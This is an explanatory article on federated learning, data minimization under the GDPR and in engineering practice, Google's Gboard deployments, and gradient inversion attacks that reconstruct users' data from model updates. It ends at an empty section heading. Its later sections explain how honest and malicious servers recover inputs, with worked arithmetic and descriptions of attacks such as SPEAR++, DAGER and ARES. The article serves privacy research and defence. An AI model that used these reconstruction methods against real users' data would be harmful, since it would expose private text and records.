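# Federated learning and data minimization: what keeping raw data on devices does and does not guarantee

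## What federated learning and data minimization mean

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data held by many separate parties, in its original form without moving that data to a common store. A coordinating server sends the current model to the parties. Each party trains the model a little on its own data and returns only the changes, which the server combines into a better shared model. Google engineers introduced the method in 2016 for mobile phones. Google has since used it to train the models that suggest the next word in Gboard, its Android keyboard, and Apple has used it for its own keyboard and for speech recognition in Siri. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also mentions systems that train on medical records from several hospitals and financial data from several banks.

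Federated learning's reputation for privacy rests on the older principle of data minimization, which holds that an organisation should collect and use no more personal data than its purpose needs. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2017) presented federated learning as a direct application of that principle, which it took from a 2012 White House report on consumer privacy. Neither term has a single settled meaning, and whether the paper was right depends on which meanings are used.

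### Training a model, centrally and in a federation

A machine learning model is essentially a long formula. It takes in numbers, such as an encoding of the words someone has typed so far, and produces a prediction, such as the likely next word. The formula contains adjustable numbers called weights; some of Gboard's language models have about three million of them. Training means finding weights that predict well. It uses a loss, a number that measures how far a prediction is from the right answer, and a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each weight increased. Moving every weight a small step against its gradient lowers the loss, and training repeats this step many times.

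A model with a single weight *w* illustrates the arithmetic of a training step. Its prediction is *w* times the input, and its loss is the square of the error. Suppose *w* starts at 1 and the training example has input 2 and correct answer 6. The prediction is 2, the error is −4 and the loss is 16. The gradient is twice the error times the input, or 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 1 + 1.6 = 2.6, which raises the prediction to 5.2 and lowers the loss to 0.64. The gradient depends on both the input and the answer, so it is derived from someone's data even though it does not look like that data.

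In centralized training, an operator copies the training data (such as typed text, photographs or patient records) into a data centre and computes all the gradients there. The operator can read all the data, and so can an intruder. Removing names does not guarantee anonymity, because an outsider may be able to identify people by matching the remaining details against other datasets.

A federation leaves the gradient computation with the clients, meaning the phones or organisations that hold the data. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round of training into five steps:

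1. The server selects some clients. Phones usually qualify only while they are idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi.
2. The selected clients download the current weights and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data and arrives at a model update: a gradient, or the total change in the weights after several steps.
4. The server collects the updates and forms an aggregate, their sum or average.
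5. The server applies the aggregate to the shared weights, and a new round begins.

Federated averaging, the original algorithm, is one way to carry out steps 3 to 5. The server never needs the examples because the gradient over everyone's pooled data is the average of the clients' gradients, weighted by how many examples each client holds. Avent and colleagues estimate that federated training on phones typically uses 50 to 5,000 devices per round and needs 500 to 10,000 rounds, which take one to ten days in total.

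### Phones and organisations

Federated learning can run across devices such as phones (cross-device) or across organisations (cross-silo). Both follow the same outline, but they differ in scale, in how members take part and sometimes in how the data is divided. A phone federation may draw on a population of up to ten billion devices. Any one phone will probably take part only once in a given task, the server does not address phones individually, and 5% or more of those in a round may drop out. A federation of organisations has perhaps 2 to 100 members, which the server can identify individually and which stay online and take part in round after round. The organisations may hold different facts about the same people, as when a local bank and a local shop share customers and train a model on the data both hold about them.

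These differences affect privacy. A phone's data are mostly about its owner, so keeping them on the phone keeps them from every company involved. A bank has already collected data about thousands of customers, and federation keeps that data from the other banks. Aggregation also hides less when there are few participants. If two banks train together and each sees the sum of their updates, each can subtract its own update to get the other's exactly. If a phone subtracts its own update from a sum over a thousand phones, it learns very little about any other individual phone.

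The definition has also changed. Avent and colleagues required that each client's raw data stay in local storage and that clients send out only narrow updates meant for immediate aggregation. Five years later, in *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) dropped that condition. Their definition instead requires that clients have full control over their data, over which computations may use them and over how well those computations anonymize them. Under the new definition, phones in Google's 2026 system can upload training data, encrypted so that only programs named in advance and running in protected hardware can decrypt them. The claim that "the data never leave the device" is therefore true of the classical method but not of every system now called federated. Daly, Eichner and colleagues also acknowledged that calling a system federated has never been enough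 to establish its privacy properties.

### Data minimization in law and in engineering

In its legal sense, data minimization is the requirement in Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) that personal data be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, tells organisations to identify the minimum amount of personal data their purpose requires and to hold that much and no more. Because the data must be "adequate", an organisation can also breach the rule by holding too little for its purpose.

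Whether data are necessary depends on the purpose. *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues, 2024) examines six data protection laws and draws two requirements from them. An organisation must fix a specific, legitimate purpose beforehand, and it must then limit itself to data that serve that purpose. In the paper's example of a loan application, age, income and job history are crucial, but the importance of information such as medical history varies between applicants, so the necessary data may differ from person to person.

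Engineers use the term "data minimization" more broadly. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four practices. Focused collection means gathering only what a particular computation needs, such as an update to one model rather than a log of keystrokes. Early aggregation means combining people's contributions as soon as possible, so that individual contributions exist only briefly. Access control means limiting who can see the data at every stage, and minimal retention means deleting both raw and processed data as soon as they are no longer needed. The design in *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) combines these practices into the single aim of limiting what data exists, where and when it exists, and who can access it.

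Only focused collection corresponds closely to Article 5(1)(c). Minimal retention falls under Article 5(1)(e), which limits how long an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people, and access control falls under the duty of security in Article 5(1)(f). No paragraph specifically covers early aggregation. The engineering and legal meanings overlap enough that an engineer and a lawyer may think they agree when they do not.

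A keyboard company that wants to know how often its users type the names of illnesses could collect only counts, add them up in memory, bar its engineers from seeing individual reports and delete those reports within seconds. This would meet the engineering standard very well, but it would not settle the legal question of whether the company's purpose requires it to process health information at all. Conversely, a clinic that keeps full, named records to treat its patients aggregates nothing, yet it may hold no more data than treatment requires. The four practices therefore cannot by themselves show that a federated system satisfies the law, a question that two European authorities took up in 2025.

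### Minimization and anonymization

Both senses of minimization concern what an organisation gathers, sees and keeps while producing a result, whereas anonymization requires that the result itself reveal nothing specific to any one person.

Google trained Gboard's language models by federated learning for several years before it set a formal limit on what a finished model might retain from one person's typing. The text stayed on the phones, the server merged the updates immediately, and engineers could see only aggregates. But if someone types an unusual street address every day, a language model may learn it and suggest it to a stranger, even if the server promptly deleted the updates that carried it. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023), the first production model with a formal limit came in February 2022, for Spanish. The limit was differential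 privacy, a mathematical bound on how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. In June 2023 Google was still replacing older models that it had launched without differential privacy.

A company can also collect everyone's raw data in one place, train on it with differential privacy and release a well-anonymized model, all without minimizing the data it collects. Data minimization and differential privacy can conflict. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK* that training with differential privacy needs more data to reach a given accuracy, so a stricter privacy guarantee for the model is a reason to collect more people's data.

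Collecting less data also does not make the remaining data anonymous. Ganesh and colleagues pruned a bank's telemarketing records on 11,162 customers to 18.75% of their original size. A model trained on the reduced data lost only 2% in accuracy, so most of the data was unnecessary for that task. Yet across their experiments, pruning did not reliably protect people's privacy. Facts about a person correlate, so an attacker who obtains the reduced records can often fill in the gaps or work out whose they are. The experiments used small datasets and simple models, but this problem is not specific to them.

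### Four parties and four questions

A privacy guarantee always holds against somebody, and in a federated system four parties matter most.

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol as designed but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. This models an employee or intruder who can store and analyse every message but cannot deploy new code. A malicious server departs from the protocol, for instance by sending a phone a manipulated model that makes the phone's update reveal more about its data. Many cryptographic protections hold only against an honest-but-curious server, so the type of server assumed is often the most important condition of a privacy guarantee.

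Another participant sees less of the traffic but more of the model. Anyone who fully controls one phone or member organisation receives the shared weights in each round it joins, can compare successive versions, and can send back corrupted updates. The last group has only the finished model and saw nothing of its training. It is by far the largest, because a company may ship a keyboard model to hundreds of millions of devices, and the owner of a compromised phone can inspect every weight.

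A defence against one of these parties may do nothing about another. Encryption that hides every update from the server leaves the finished model just as it would have been, along with anything it has memorized. Avent and colleagues make the converse point, that a system with strong protection against a malicious analyst may have none against a malicious server. Any claim that a federated system "protects privacy" therefore needs unpacking, and four questions do most of the work:

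1. What leaves the device (or, in a federation of organisations, the organisation)?
2. Who can read it?
3. What can they infer from it?
4. Whom must one trust for the answers to hold?

Central collection is a useful baseline. All the data leave the device, and the operator can read them directly, with little need for inference. Users must trust the operator completely, including to delete the data as promised and to protect them from intruders. Classical federated learning improves on this by keeping the raw data on the device, but McMahan and colleagues wrote that it still requires some trust in the server.

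The same paper notes that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it, and will generally contain much less. This theorem sets only an upper limit, so an update can still contain nearly all of the information in the data. A footnote gives the example of a simple model that represents a text by the words that occur in it, with one input for each word in the vocabulary. The gradient is zero for every word the user did not type, so the non-zero entries show exactly which words the user typed.

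## The original system: federated averaging on phones

The engineers who invented federated learning faced both privacy and bandwidth problems, and most of their first paper concerns bandwidth. Phones upload slowly and go offline without warning. Konečný, McMahan and colleagues (2016) estimated in a companion paper, *Federated Optimization*, that a realistic system might manage only one round of communication a day. Ordinary training takes many thousands of small steps, so a server waiting for a new batch of phones before each step could need months to produce a useful model. Computation on an idle, charging phone is a minor constraint by comparison. McMahan and colleagues therefore looked for a way to improve the model more with each message.

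### Averaging whole models

In the baseline, FedSGD, each selected phone computes one gradient over all its data, and the shared model moves by one step per round. Federated averaging lets each phone take many steps before it sends anything back. The phone splits its examples into small batches, adjusts its copy of the weights after each batch, and may go through its data several times. With 600 examples, batches of 10 and five passes, it takes 300 steps per round instead of one and still sends a single message.

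The server then combines the results, giving each phone a weight in proportion to its number of examples. If phone *k* trained on *n*ₖ examples and arrived at the value *w*ₖ, and the phones in the round hold *n* examples between them, then

new *w* = (*n*₁/*n*) × *w*₁ + (*n*₂/*n*) × *w*₂ + … + (*n*ₘ/*n*) × *w*ₘ

where *m* is the number of phones in the round. The server does this separately for every weight in the model.

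Suppose three phones with 10, 30 and 60 examples return the values 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1 for one weight. The new shared value is the average weighted by number of examples, 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.12 + 0.27 + 0.66 = 1.05. This counts every example equally, so the third phone accounts for more than half of the result. A plain average of the three phones' values would give about 1.07. The phones can also send changes instead of values, with the same result. If the shared value was 1.0 when the round began, they would send +0.2, −0.1 and +0.1, and adding the weighted average of +0.05 to 1.0 gives 1.05.

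With one step per phone, this procedure gives exactly the result of a step on the pooled data. With 300 steps it does not, because each phone's copy of the model drifts towards whatever suits that phone's examples. No general theorem guarantees that the average of several drifted neural networks is a good network, so the case for the method was experimental. Two networks that start from different random weights can average to something worse than either, but McMahan and colleagues found that the average usually works when all the copies start the round from the same weights, as they do here.

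### The savings in communication

McMahan and colleagues ran all of the paper's experiments on simulated clients, not phones. They divided existing datasets among the clients and counted the rounds each method needed to reach a fixed accuracy. In most tests, a tenth of the clients took part in each round; in the largest, 200 did.

| Task and target accuracy | Clients | Rounds, FedSGD | Rounds, federated averaging |
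|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 99%, examples shuffled | 100 | 626 | 18 |
| Handwritten digits, 99%, most clients holding only two digits | 100 | 483 | 173 |
| Next character in Shakespeare, 54%, lines shuffled | 1,146 | 2,488 | 192 |
| Next character in Shakespeare, 54%, one client per speaking role | 1,146 | 3,906 | 41 |
| Small colour photographs, 80% | 100 | 3,750 | 280 |
| Next word in social media posts, 10.5% | over 500,000 | 820 | 35 |

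For each task, the table gives the best result that the paper reports with that many clients per round. When all 100 clients took part in every round, the digits task needed 16 rounds with shuffled examples and 97 with the two-digit division. The second row is a deliberately difficult test, in which one client may have seen only threes and sevens. Averaging still cut the number of rounds by a factor of 2.8, compared with nearly 35 for shuffled data, but some settings took twice as many rounds as the baseline. Too many local passes could also make training stall or diverge. For Shakespeare, the uneven division, which resembles real phones more closely, was easier than the shuffled one. McMahan and colleagues conjectured that a few roles with very many lines made the extra local training worthwhile.

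The experiment in the last row comes closest to the intended use. It trained a model with about five million weights on 10 million public posts, grouped by author, to predict the next word from a vocabulary of 10,000. At 10.5% accuracy, the model's first guess was right about one time in ten, which is modest but enough to be useful in a row of keyboard suggestions. Fewer rounds mean fewer uploads from people's phones, though each upload then reflects more local training.

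### Gboard

Google announced the first live test in April 2017 in *Federated Learning*, a post on its research blog (McMahan and Ramage, 2017). The test used Gboard's query suggestions, which offer a search for nearby restaurants when someone types "Let's eat at Charlie's". Whenever the keyboard showed a suggestion, the phone stored a record of the context and whether the user clicked, and training used those records.

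*Applied Federated Learning* (Yang, Andrew and colleagues, 2018) describes the system in detail. Google had already trained one model in its data centre to propose suggestions, and the federated model decided only whether to show them. The federated model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of a click. The inputs included the hour, the day of the week and the user's past clicks. The server tried to start a training round every five minutes. Each round aimed for 100 phones but could go ahead with 80, and phones had two minutes to report. In a live test, the first version raised the click rate by 14.5%, mostly by hiding about a third of the suggestions. A later version raised it by 51%.

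The engineers had to build the system without seeing any of the training data. They chose the model's design using synthetic data and a few handmade and donated examples, and afterwards checked the individual weights for oddities. Not seeing the data made some mistakes harder to avoid. For example, the team meant to train on English speakers in the United States and Canada, but many of the phones that joined were in India, where Android often defaults to US English. The measured error rose during the American day, when those phones made up more of each round.

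Hard, Rao and colleagues (2018) then applied federated averaging to next-word prediction in *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction*. They trained a network of 1.4 million weights over 3,000 rounds, which took four to five days and involved 1.5 million clients and 600 million sentences. For comparison, they trained the same network in a data centre on 7.5 billion sentences that Google had logged from consenting users. On text stored on phones, the federated model's first guess was right 15.8% of the time, against 15.0% for the data centre's model and 12.5% for the older system. In live use the two networks performed almost equally well, and users clicked their predictions equally often. Hard and colleagues cautioned that the two training runs used different optimization methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of federation. It does show that Google could do this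 task without the central log and with no measurable loss in performance.

Google's researchers attributed the federated model's advantage over the model trained on server logs to better data. The logs held short, sporadically sampled snippets that people had typed in Google's own apps, and Google had stripped them of identifying details. The phones' caches had none of these limits. They held full-length text from other companies' apps as well as Google's, and two thirds of it came from chat. Federated learning let Google collect less text while training on more revealing text. Whether that counts as data minimization depends on whether the principle limits only collection or also use.

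### The argument from minimization

McMahan and colleagues based their privacy argument on the White House's *Consumer Data Privacy in a Networked World* (2012). This policy report, which had no legal force, proposed a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights and asked Congress to enact it. Under the bill's sixth principle, Focused Collection, companies should collect "only as much personal data as they need" for specified purposes, and should securely dispose of the data or remove identifying details once they no longer need it.

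Federated learning seems to fit both halves of data minimization, limiting what is collected and how long it is kept. A model update contains much less information than a log of typed text, and the server doesn't need to keep it after adding it to the total. McMahan and colleagues also pointed out that the averaging does not depend on who sent which update, so phones could send them through an anonymizing network such as Tor or through a trusted third party.

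By the White House's wording, though, the first system collected too much, because the server needed only the average of the updates. McMahan and Ramage acknowledged this in their announcement, which described a cryptographic protocol, still in development, that would give the server only the average. Until that protocol was in use, the server received a hundred individual updates to compute one average. Yang and colleagues wrote that phones transmitted only the minimal information necessary for training. That is a fair description compared with uploading the text, but training required less information than the server received.

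The second half of the principle depends on how the operator runs the server. The paper said that updates can be short-lived, but the mathematics of averaging does not require a server to discard them. Hard and colleagues reported that Gboard's server held updates only in memory and discarded each one immediately after adding it to the sum. They acknowledged that users had to trust the server not to scrutinize individual uploads, but argued that this was still better than trusting it with the text.

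### How much an update can hold

The remaining part of the argument is a theorem. Let *S* be any fact about a person, *D* the data on that person's phone and *U* the update that the phone computes from *D* and a model the server already has. Write *I*(*S*; *U*) for the mutual information between *S* and *U*, which measures in bits how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The update depends on the person only through the data, and the data processing inequality then states that

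*I*(*S*; *U*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *D*)

An observer who sees only the update can therefore learn no more about the person than one who reads the whole phone cache.

The inequality is a very weak guarantee because it limits what an update can reveal only to everything in the raw data. It would hold if the phone sent the user's text with the letters in reverse order, which would give the server everything, and also if the phone sent only the number of words typed, which would give the server almost nothing. The inventors expected that updates would usually contain much less than the raw data, but that is an empirical claim about particular models and does not follow from the inequality. The limit also rises with the amount of information in the raw data, and Gboard's phones cached fuller data than its servers logged.

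A model update can be much larger than the text it was trained on, so it is not necessarily too small to carry that text. For Gboard's next-word model, each client trained on about 400 sentences. The logged sentences averaged 4.1 words, which would make about 1,640 words per client. Picking one word from a vocabulary of 10,000 takes at most 13.3 bits, so the text fits into less than three kilobytes. An update of 1.4 million numbers, at the usual four bytes each, takes up 5.6 megabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much. The sentences on the phones were probably longer than the truncated ones in the logs, but the update would still be about 200 times as large as the text if there were ten times as much of it. Konečný and colleagues described updates as orders of magnitude smaller than the original data, which is right for their example of a phone full of videos.

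An update can be large enough to hold the typed text without containing it, or without anyone being able to extract it. *A Quantitative Metric for Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates the mutual information between gradients and the data behind them to measure how much leaks. The leakage varied with training progress and data distribution, so no single figure describes leakage in federated learning. *Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) showed that an attacker with a phone's updates to Gboard's next-word model could recover the typed words with high accuracy.

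The inventors of federated averaging noted in a footnote that updates to a bag-of-words model reveal exactly which words a user typed. They added that summed gradients from a dense model, such as an image network, are a harder target, though attacks remain possible. Some early keyboard models were easier targets. Gboard's query-suggestion model was a logistic regression with a separate input for each hour of the day. In a logistic regression, the gradient for each weight is the prediction error times the input, so an input that is always zero leaves its weight unchanged. The weights that changed in a phone's update would therefore show the hours at which its owner had typed things that triggered suggestions. Yang and colleagues stated that they had used neither secure aggregation nor differential privacy in that work.

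The next-word model in the 2017 paper has a similar weakness. It looks up each typed word in a table with one row per vocabulary word, and local training changes only the rows for words that occur in the user's text. The footnote's warning therefore applied to part of the model that the paper presented as its most realistic test.

### What the design removes and what it leaves

Federated averaging still exposes less data to an intruder than central collection does. Someone who breaks into a conventional data centre can take everything the company has logged and not yet deleted, perhaps years of it. The early Gboard server held only the current round's updates, about 100 of them in the query-suggestion system, and the finished averages. There was no stored dataset for this model that could be stolen in a breach or handed over under a court order.

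Federated learning also makes data harder to reuse. A company that keeps a log of typed text can later decide to mine it for advertising, but one that keeps only the weights of a next-word model has little to mine. Konečný and colleagues listed among the design's attractions that updates are less useful for other purposes and that whoever trains the model has less liability.

Deleting updates immediately protects people from an intruder who arrives later, but not from the operator or an intruder who already has access. With 100 phones reporting every five minutes, a server handles up to 28,800 updates a day, and anyone secretly copying them all would soon have a dataset. Konečný and colleagues wrote that federated learning can limit the attack surface to the device alone, rather than the device and the cloud. That is true of the raw data, but the updates still pass through the cloud.

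Besides its model update, each phone in the query-suggestion system sent operational metrics, such as the model's loss and statistics about the data it had processed. Weighted averaging also requires the number of examples, which on a keyboard reflects how much the owner types. Google still kept training data on its servers. McMahan and Ramage introduced federated learning as an additional approach alongside central training. The model that proposed Gboard's search suggestions had learned from a corpus of chat data on Google's servers, and the 7.5 billion logged sentences existed throughout the next-word experiment. The design removes the need for a new central dataset for each model trained in this way.

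Company procedures determined who could read an individual update. According to Zhang and colleagues, as of 2023 a service team separate from Gboard ran the system, which neither logged individual updates nor gave anyone access to them. Google enforced this with access lists, code review and a rule that sensitive operations need more than one person's approval. Gboard's engineers could see the shared model after each round. Users could switch federated learning off. With substantial effort they could also inspect the program on their phones, as Daly and colleagues noted in their 2026 account of the old system, but they could not check what the server ran.

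The finished model can also expose what people type, because averaging does not stop it from memorizing unusual text. *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* (2019), a Google paper on how Gboard could learn new words from users' typing, acknowledges that the risk of unintended memorization remains even though the words themselves never go to the server. That acknowledgment is in tension with the 2017 announcement's promise of smarter models "all while ensuring privacy".

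*Federated Learning in Practice*, a 2024 review by Daly, Eichner and colleagues on Google's team, divides the method's history into periods and assesses each against several privacy principles. It credits federated learning from 2017 to 2020 with data minimization, because data stayed on devices and servers combined narrow updates immediately. Its anonymization entry for that period begins "No formal anonymization". The review adds that a dishonest or compromised service provider could have analysed individual updates to infer private details about participants.

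## Reconstructing data from one device's update

Gradient inversion means reconstructing training examples from a model update. A server that receives each client's update separately, as Gboard's early server did, has the best chance of success because no other client's data are mixed in. For the simplest kind of network layer, the server only has to divide one number by another.

### The exact case

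In a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and adds another adjustable number, the bias. Many networks then apply ReLU, which passes on a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. Only neurons with a positive total, called active neurons, contribute to the gradient.

Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on be the inputs, and let *δ*, the error signal, be the rate at which the loss rises as the neuron's total increases. Raising the first weight by a small amount raises the total by *x*₁ times that amount, so that weight's gradient is *δ* × *x*₁. Raising the bias by a small amount raises the total by the same amount, so the bias's gradient is *δ*. The update contains both gradients, and dividing the first by the second gives *x*₁.

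Suppose the input is (0.2, 0.7, 0.5), perhaps the brightness of three pixels, and the error signal is −0.4. Then

weight gradient = −0.4 × (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) = (−0.08, −0.28, −0.20)

bias gradient = −0.4

weight gradient ÷ bias gradient = (0.2, 0.7, 0.5)

The server recovers the input exactly, without knowing the correct answer for the example. If the client sends the change in its weights after one training step instead of the gradient, the step size multiplies both numbers and cancels out. The method fails if the neuron is inactive or the error signal is zero. It returns raw data only when applied to the network's first layer. In a deeper layer, it returns the values that the earlier layers produced. According to *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Phong and colleagues had described the leak by 2017, the year federated averaging was formally published.

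A client normally averages the gradient over a batch of examples, so the division returns a mixture of their inputs. With a second example whose input is (0.6, 0.1, 0.9) and error signal is 0.2, the summed weight gradient is (0.04, −0.26, −0.02), the summed bias gradient is −0.2, and the division gives (−0.2, 1.3, 0.1). This matches neither example, and two of its values fall outside the 0 to 1 brightness range. But if another neuron is active only for the second example, division at that neuron returns (0.6, 0.1, 0.9). The server can run this input through its own copy of the model, compute its contribution to the first neuron's gradients, subtract that and divide again to get the first example.

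Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, used this subtraction to attack large batches. A neuron can single out an example only if it lies at the edge of the batch, so earlier attacks missed examples in the middle. Subtracting the outer examples exposes the inner ones. Before each subtraction, the server checks that the candidate is a real example and not a mixture. It tries every possible label and accepts the candidate only if one of them reproduces the error signals in the update. With a server that followed the protocol and an ordinary network with random weights, the attack recovered 94–100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128. Atypical examples, such as unusually dark pictures, leaked first.

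*SPEAR++* (2025) reconstructs training data without needing isolated examples. The weight gradient of a whole layer is the product of two tables of numbers, one holding the error signals and the other the inputs. Infinitely many pairs of tables have the same product, but ReLU sets about half of the true error signals to zero, which almost always identifies the right pair. An earlier attack, SPEAR, searched for that pair by random sampling and became impractically slow at about 25 examples. *SPEAR++* uses an optimization method instead. On a network whose first layer had 4,000 neurons, it reconstructed all 100 test batches of 150 small colour photographs, and the copies looked identical to the originals. At 210 photographs, it succeeded on 77% of batches with one optimizer and 7% with another. With 1,000 neurons, it recovered every batch of 65 but no batch of 150.

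Both attacks are powerful, but only against networks that begin with a fully connected layer, which are common for tables of records and rare for photographs. *SPEAR++* also needs at least as many input numbers per example as there are examples in the batch. A small photograph has 3,072 input numbers, but a bank record may have 20, which would limit the attack to batches of at most 20 records.

### Searching for data that fit

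For other networks the attacker can search. The server knows the model and the gradient that the client sent, so it can invent an example, compute the gradient that this example would have produced, and adjust the example until the two gradients match. In symbols, it looks for the data *x* and label *y* that minimize

*D*(gradient from (*x*, *y*), observed gradient) + *λ* × *R*(*x*)

where *D* measures the distance between two gradients, *R* is a penalty for implausible data and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

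The search can go wrong because different data can produce the same gradient. In the earlier example of a model with one weight, a weight of 1, an input of 2 and a correct answer of 6 gave a gradient of −16. With the same weight, an input of 1 with answer 9 also gives −16, as does an input of 4 with answer 6, because one number cannot determine two unknowns. A network with millions of weights has a gradient with millions of numbers. That may be enough to reconstruct one photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 unknowns, but a batch of 64 such photographs has 9.6 million.

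Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han introduced the search in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). They measured the plain distance between gradients, used no penalty and started from random noise. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues note in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) that the code Zhu's team released worked on shallow networks with smooth activation functions, which are very different from the networks people deploy. Jonas Geiping and colleagues improved the method in *Inverting Gradients* (2020). They compared the direction of the two gradients and ignored their size, and they penalized large differences between neighbouring pixels because real photographs are mostly smooth. This recovered higher-resolution images from ResNets, a widely used family of deep image networks. Later attacks of this type still rely on matching gradients.

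Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, tested Geiping's attack with 24,000 search steps per attempt. Larger batches, higher resolution, deeper networks and better-trained models all made the reconstructions worse. An attack on one image with the 50-layer ResNet did worse than one on 64 images with the 18-layer version. Images were also harder to reconstruct when others in the batch had the same label. When a batch contained four images with one label, the gradient of one of them was almost parallel to the gradient of all four (a cosine similarity of 0.95), so the search could hardly tell them apart.

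Guo and colleagues also give a theorem in which the bound on the reconstruction error grows with the square root of batch size and of resolution. The theorem assumes that the matching problem has a single minimum, but they attribute the failures on deeper networks to the search getting stuck in local minima, so their experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

### Why text is easier

Words come from a fixed list, and a language model looks up each input word in a table with one row per word. Only the rows for words the person typed receive a gradient, so the server can read those words directly from the update, without a search. Combining several examples in one update also hides text much less than it hides images. Two photographs that activate the same neuron blur together, but an update from two sentences still has gradients in the rows for both sets of words.

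The gradients at the model's output also reveal what the person typed. A next-word model gives each vocabulary word a probability, and with the standard loss the gradient for a word's score is that probability, minus 1 if the person typed the word. If the model gave "home" 0.30 and "hospital" 0.02, and the person typed "hospital", the gradients are 0.30 and −0.98, and "hospital" has the only negative entry. This matters for language models that reuse the input table for the output, as some do, because every row then receives a gradient but the signs still identify the typed word. Attacks on images often have to assume that the server knows the labels, but in next-word prediction the label is the private text, and the server can infer it from the update. It is therefore much less surprising that Suliman and Leith recovered typed words from updates to Gboard's model than that an attack can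 recover a photograph.

An attacker can learn the words from the rows and signs, but not their order. To find the order, the attacker can test candidate sentences from a finite set against the rest of the gradient. Each row of a layer's weight gradient is a weighted sum of the inputs the layer received. A wrong opening phrase produces an input that no such sum can match, so the attacker can discard it and try another. With DAGER, an attack on large language models that Petrov and colleagues published in 2024, a server that only observes updates can use this structure to recover text exactly.

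### When the server manipulates the model

A malicious server can choose weights that make a neuron single out one example, rather than relying on this to happen by chance. Diana and colleagues did so for tables of records, which many researchers had thought safer than images. Their server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias, so each neuron is active for all records beyond a different threshold. Two neighbouring neurons are active for the same records except those between their thresholds. Subtracting one neuron's rescaled gradient from the other's leaves only the contribution of the records in between. If there is one such record, division recovers it. If there are more, the server sends out a new model in the next round with more closely spaced thresholds in that range.

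The attacker also needs to know when it has succeeded. A failed reconstruction is easy to spot in an image of a face but not in an income record, where false values look like real ones. In the attack by Diana and colleagues, the server draws new weights for the network's last layer in every round. A slice with one record then keeps returning multiples of that record, while a slice with several returns a mixture whose proportions change, so the server can tell which slices hold a single record.

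The attack was tested on one client with 2,048 records from a US income dataset and a three-layer fully connected network. The server recovered every record within 11 rounds and had certified them all as correct by round 12, using no prior knowledge except the possible range of each column. The best earlier attack had recovered nearly 1,000 correct records after four rounds, but it also produced about 430 false ones that the attacker could not tell apart from the correct ones.

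*ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the division trick to small image networks that begin with convolutional layers, which scan a picture for local patterns. The server changes only the weights, not the architecture. It applies the division to a fully connected layer deeper in the network, which gives intermediate values instead of pixels. To make these values informative, it gives the first convolutional layer random weights and sets the later ones to pass their input through unchanged. It then looks for the simplest image that could have produced the values, because natural images compress well, as they do in a JPEG file.

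On a four-layer network, Gong and colleagues reconstructed ImageNet photographs from batches of 256 with a typical pixel error of under 1% of the brightness range. The best search-based attack in their comparison had an error of about 11% at batches of 32 and produced nothing recognizable at 256. But a four-layer network is very small by current standards, and the attack requires giving up all the later convolutional layers.

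A manipulated model would also make poor predictions, which a client could notice. Guo and colleagues consider such attacks impractical because clients can detect them, and recommend that clients check each model they receive. The five steps of a federated round do not include this check. Diana and colleagues assume that clients train on whatever model they receive, and describe how to give the later layers realistic-looking weights.

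### The case for doubt

The strongest evidence for doubting these attacks comes from Valadi and colleagues, most of whom work at Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that makes federated learning software. They attacked five modern image networks, all trained on ImageNet at the usual 224 by 224 pixels, using a server that followed the protocol. The conditions favoured the attacker because each update came from a single photograph, the server knew the label, and the researchers had switched off dropout, a source of randomness in training. The attack recovered recognizable structure from only one network, Swin-T, and that was partial. It recovered faint traces of colour from two others and almost pure noise from the last two. It failed completely against three object detectors, which find and label things within a picture, when clients trained them in the normal way.

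An attack may fail only because its search method is poor, so Valadi and colleagues also tested whether improving the match to the device's update would lead a search to the true photograph. They moved from random noise to the photograph in small steps and compared each step with ten random steps of the same length. For the detectors, at least one random step improved the match more than the step towards the photograph in 88 to 97% of comparisons, so a search starting from noise could not find the photograph by following improvements in the match.

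Even so, the results do not rule out recovering a photograph from the gradients. Two of the networks passed this test on small images, with a clear slope leading to the target, and still resisted the attack, so a better attack might succeed. Vulnerability also depended on design details chosen for reasons other than privacy. An 18-layer ResNet leaked its images when normalization came before each convolution and resisted when it came after. Valadi and colleagues leave open whether their results carry over to other kinds of data, and they state that their conclusions do not cover attackers who have learned what the client's data usually look like. GradViT, an earlier attack, used such knowledge to reconstruct full-size images from vision transformers.

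In *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor and Spain's data protection agency also wrote that reconstruction is "complicated and will only work for a fraction of the training data", depending on the set-up. They gave no figures. For a photograph in a large modern network, their estimate if anything overstates how much an attacker can recover. It is wrong for a fully connected network that trains on one batch, where *SPEAR++* recovered everything, and it is a poor guide to text.

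### Conditions in real deployments

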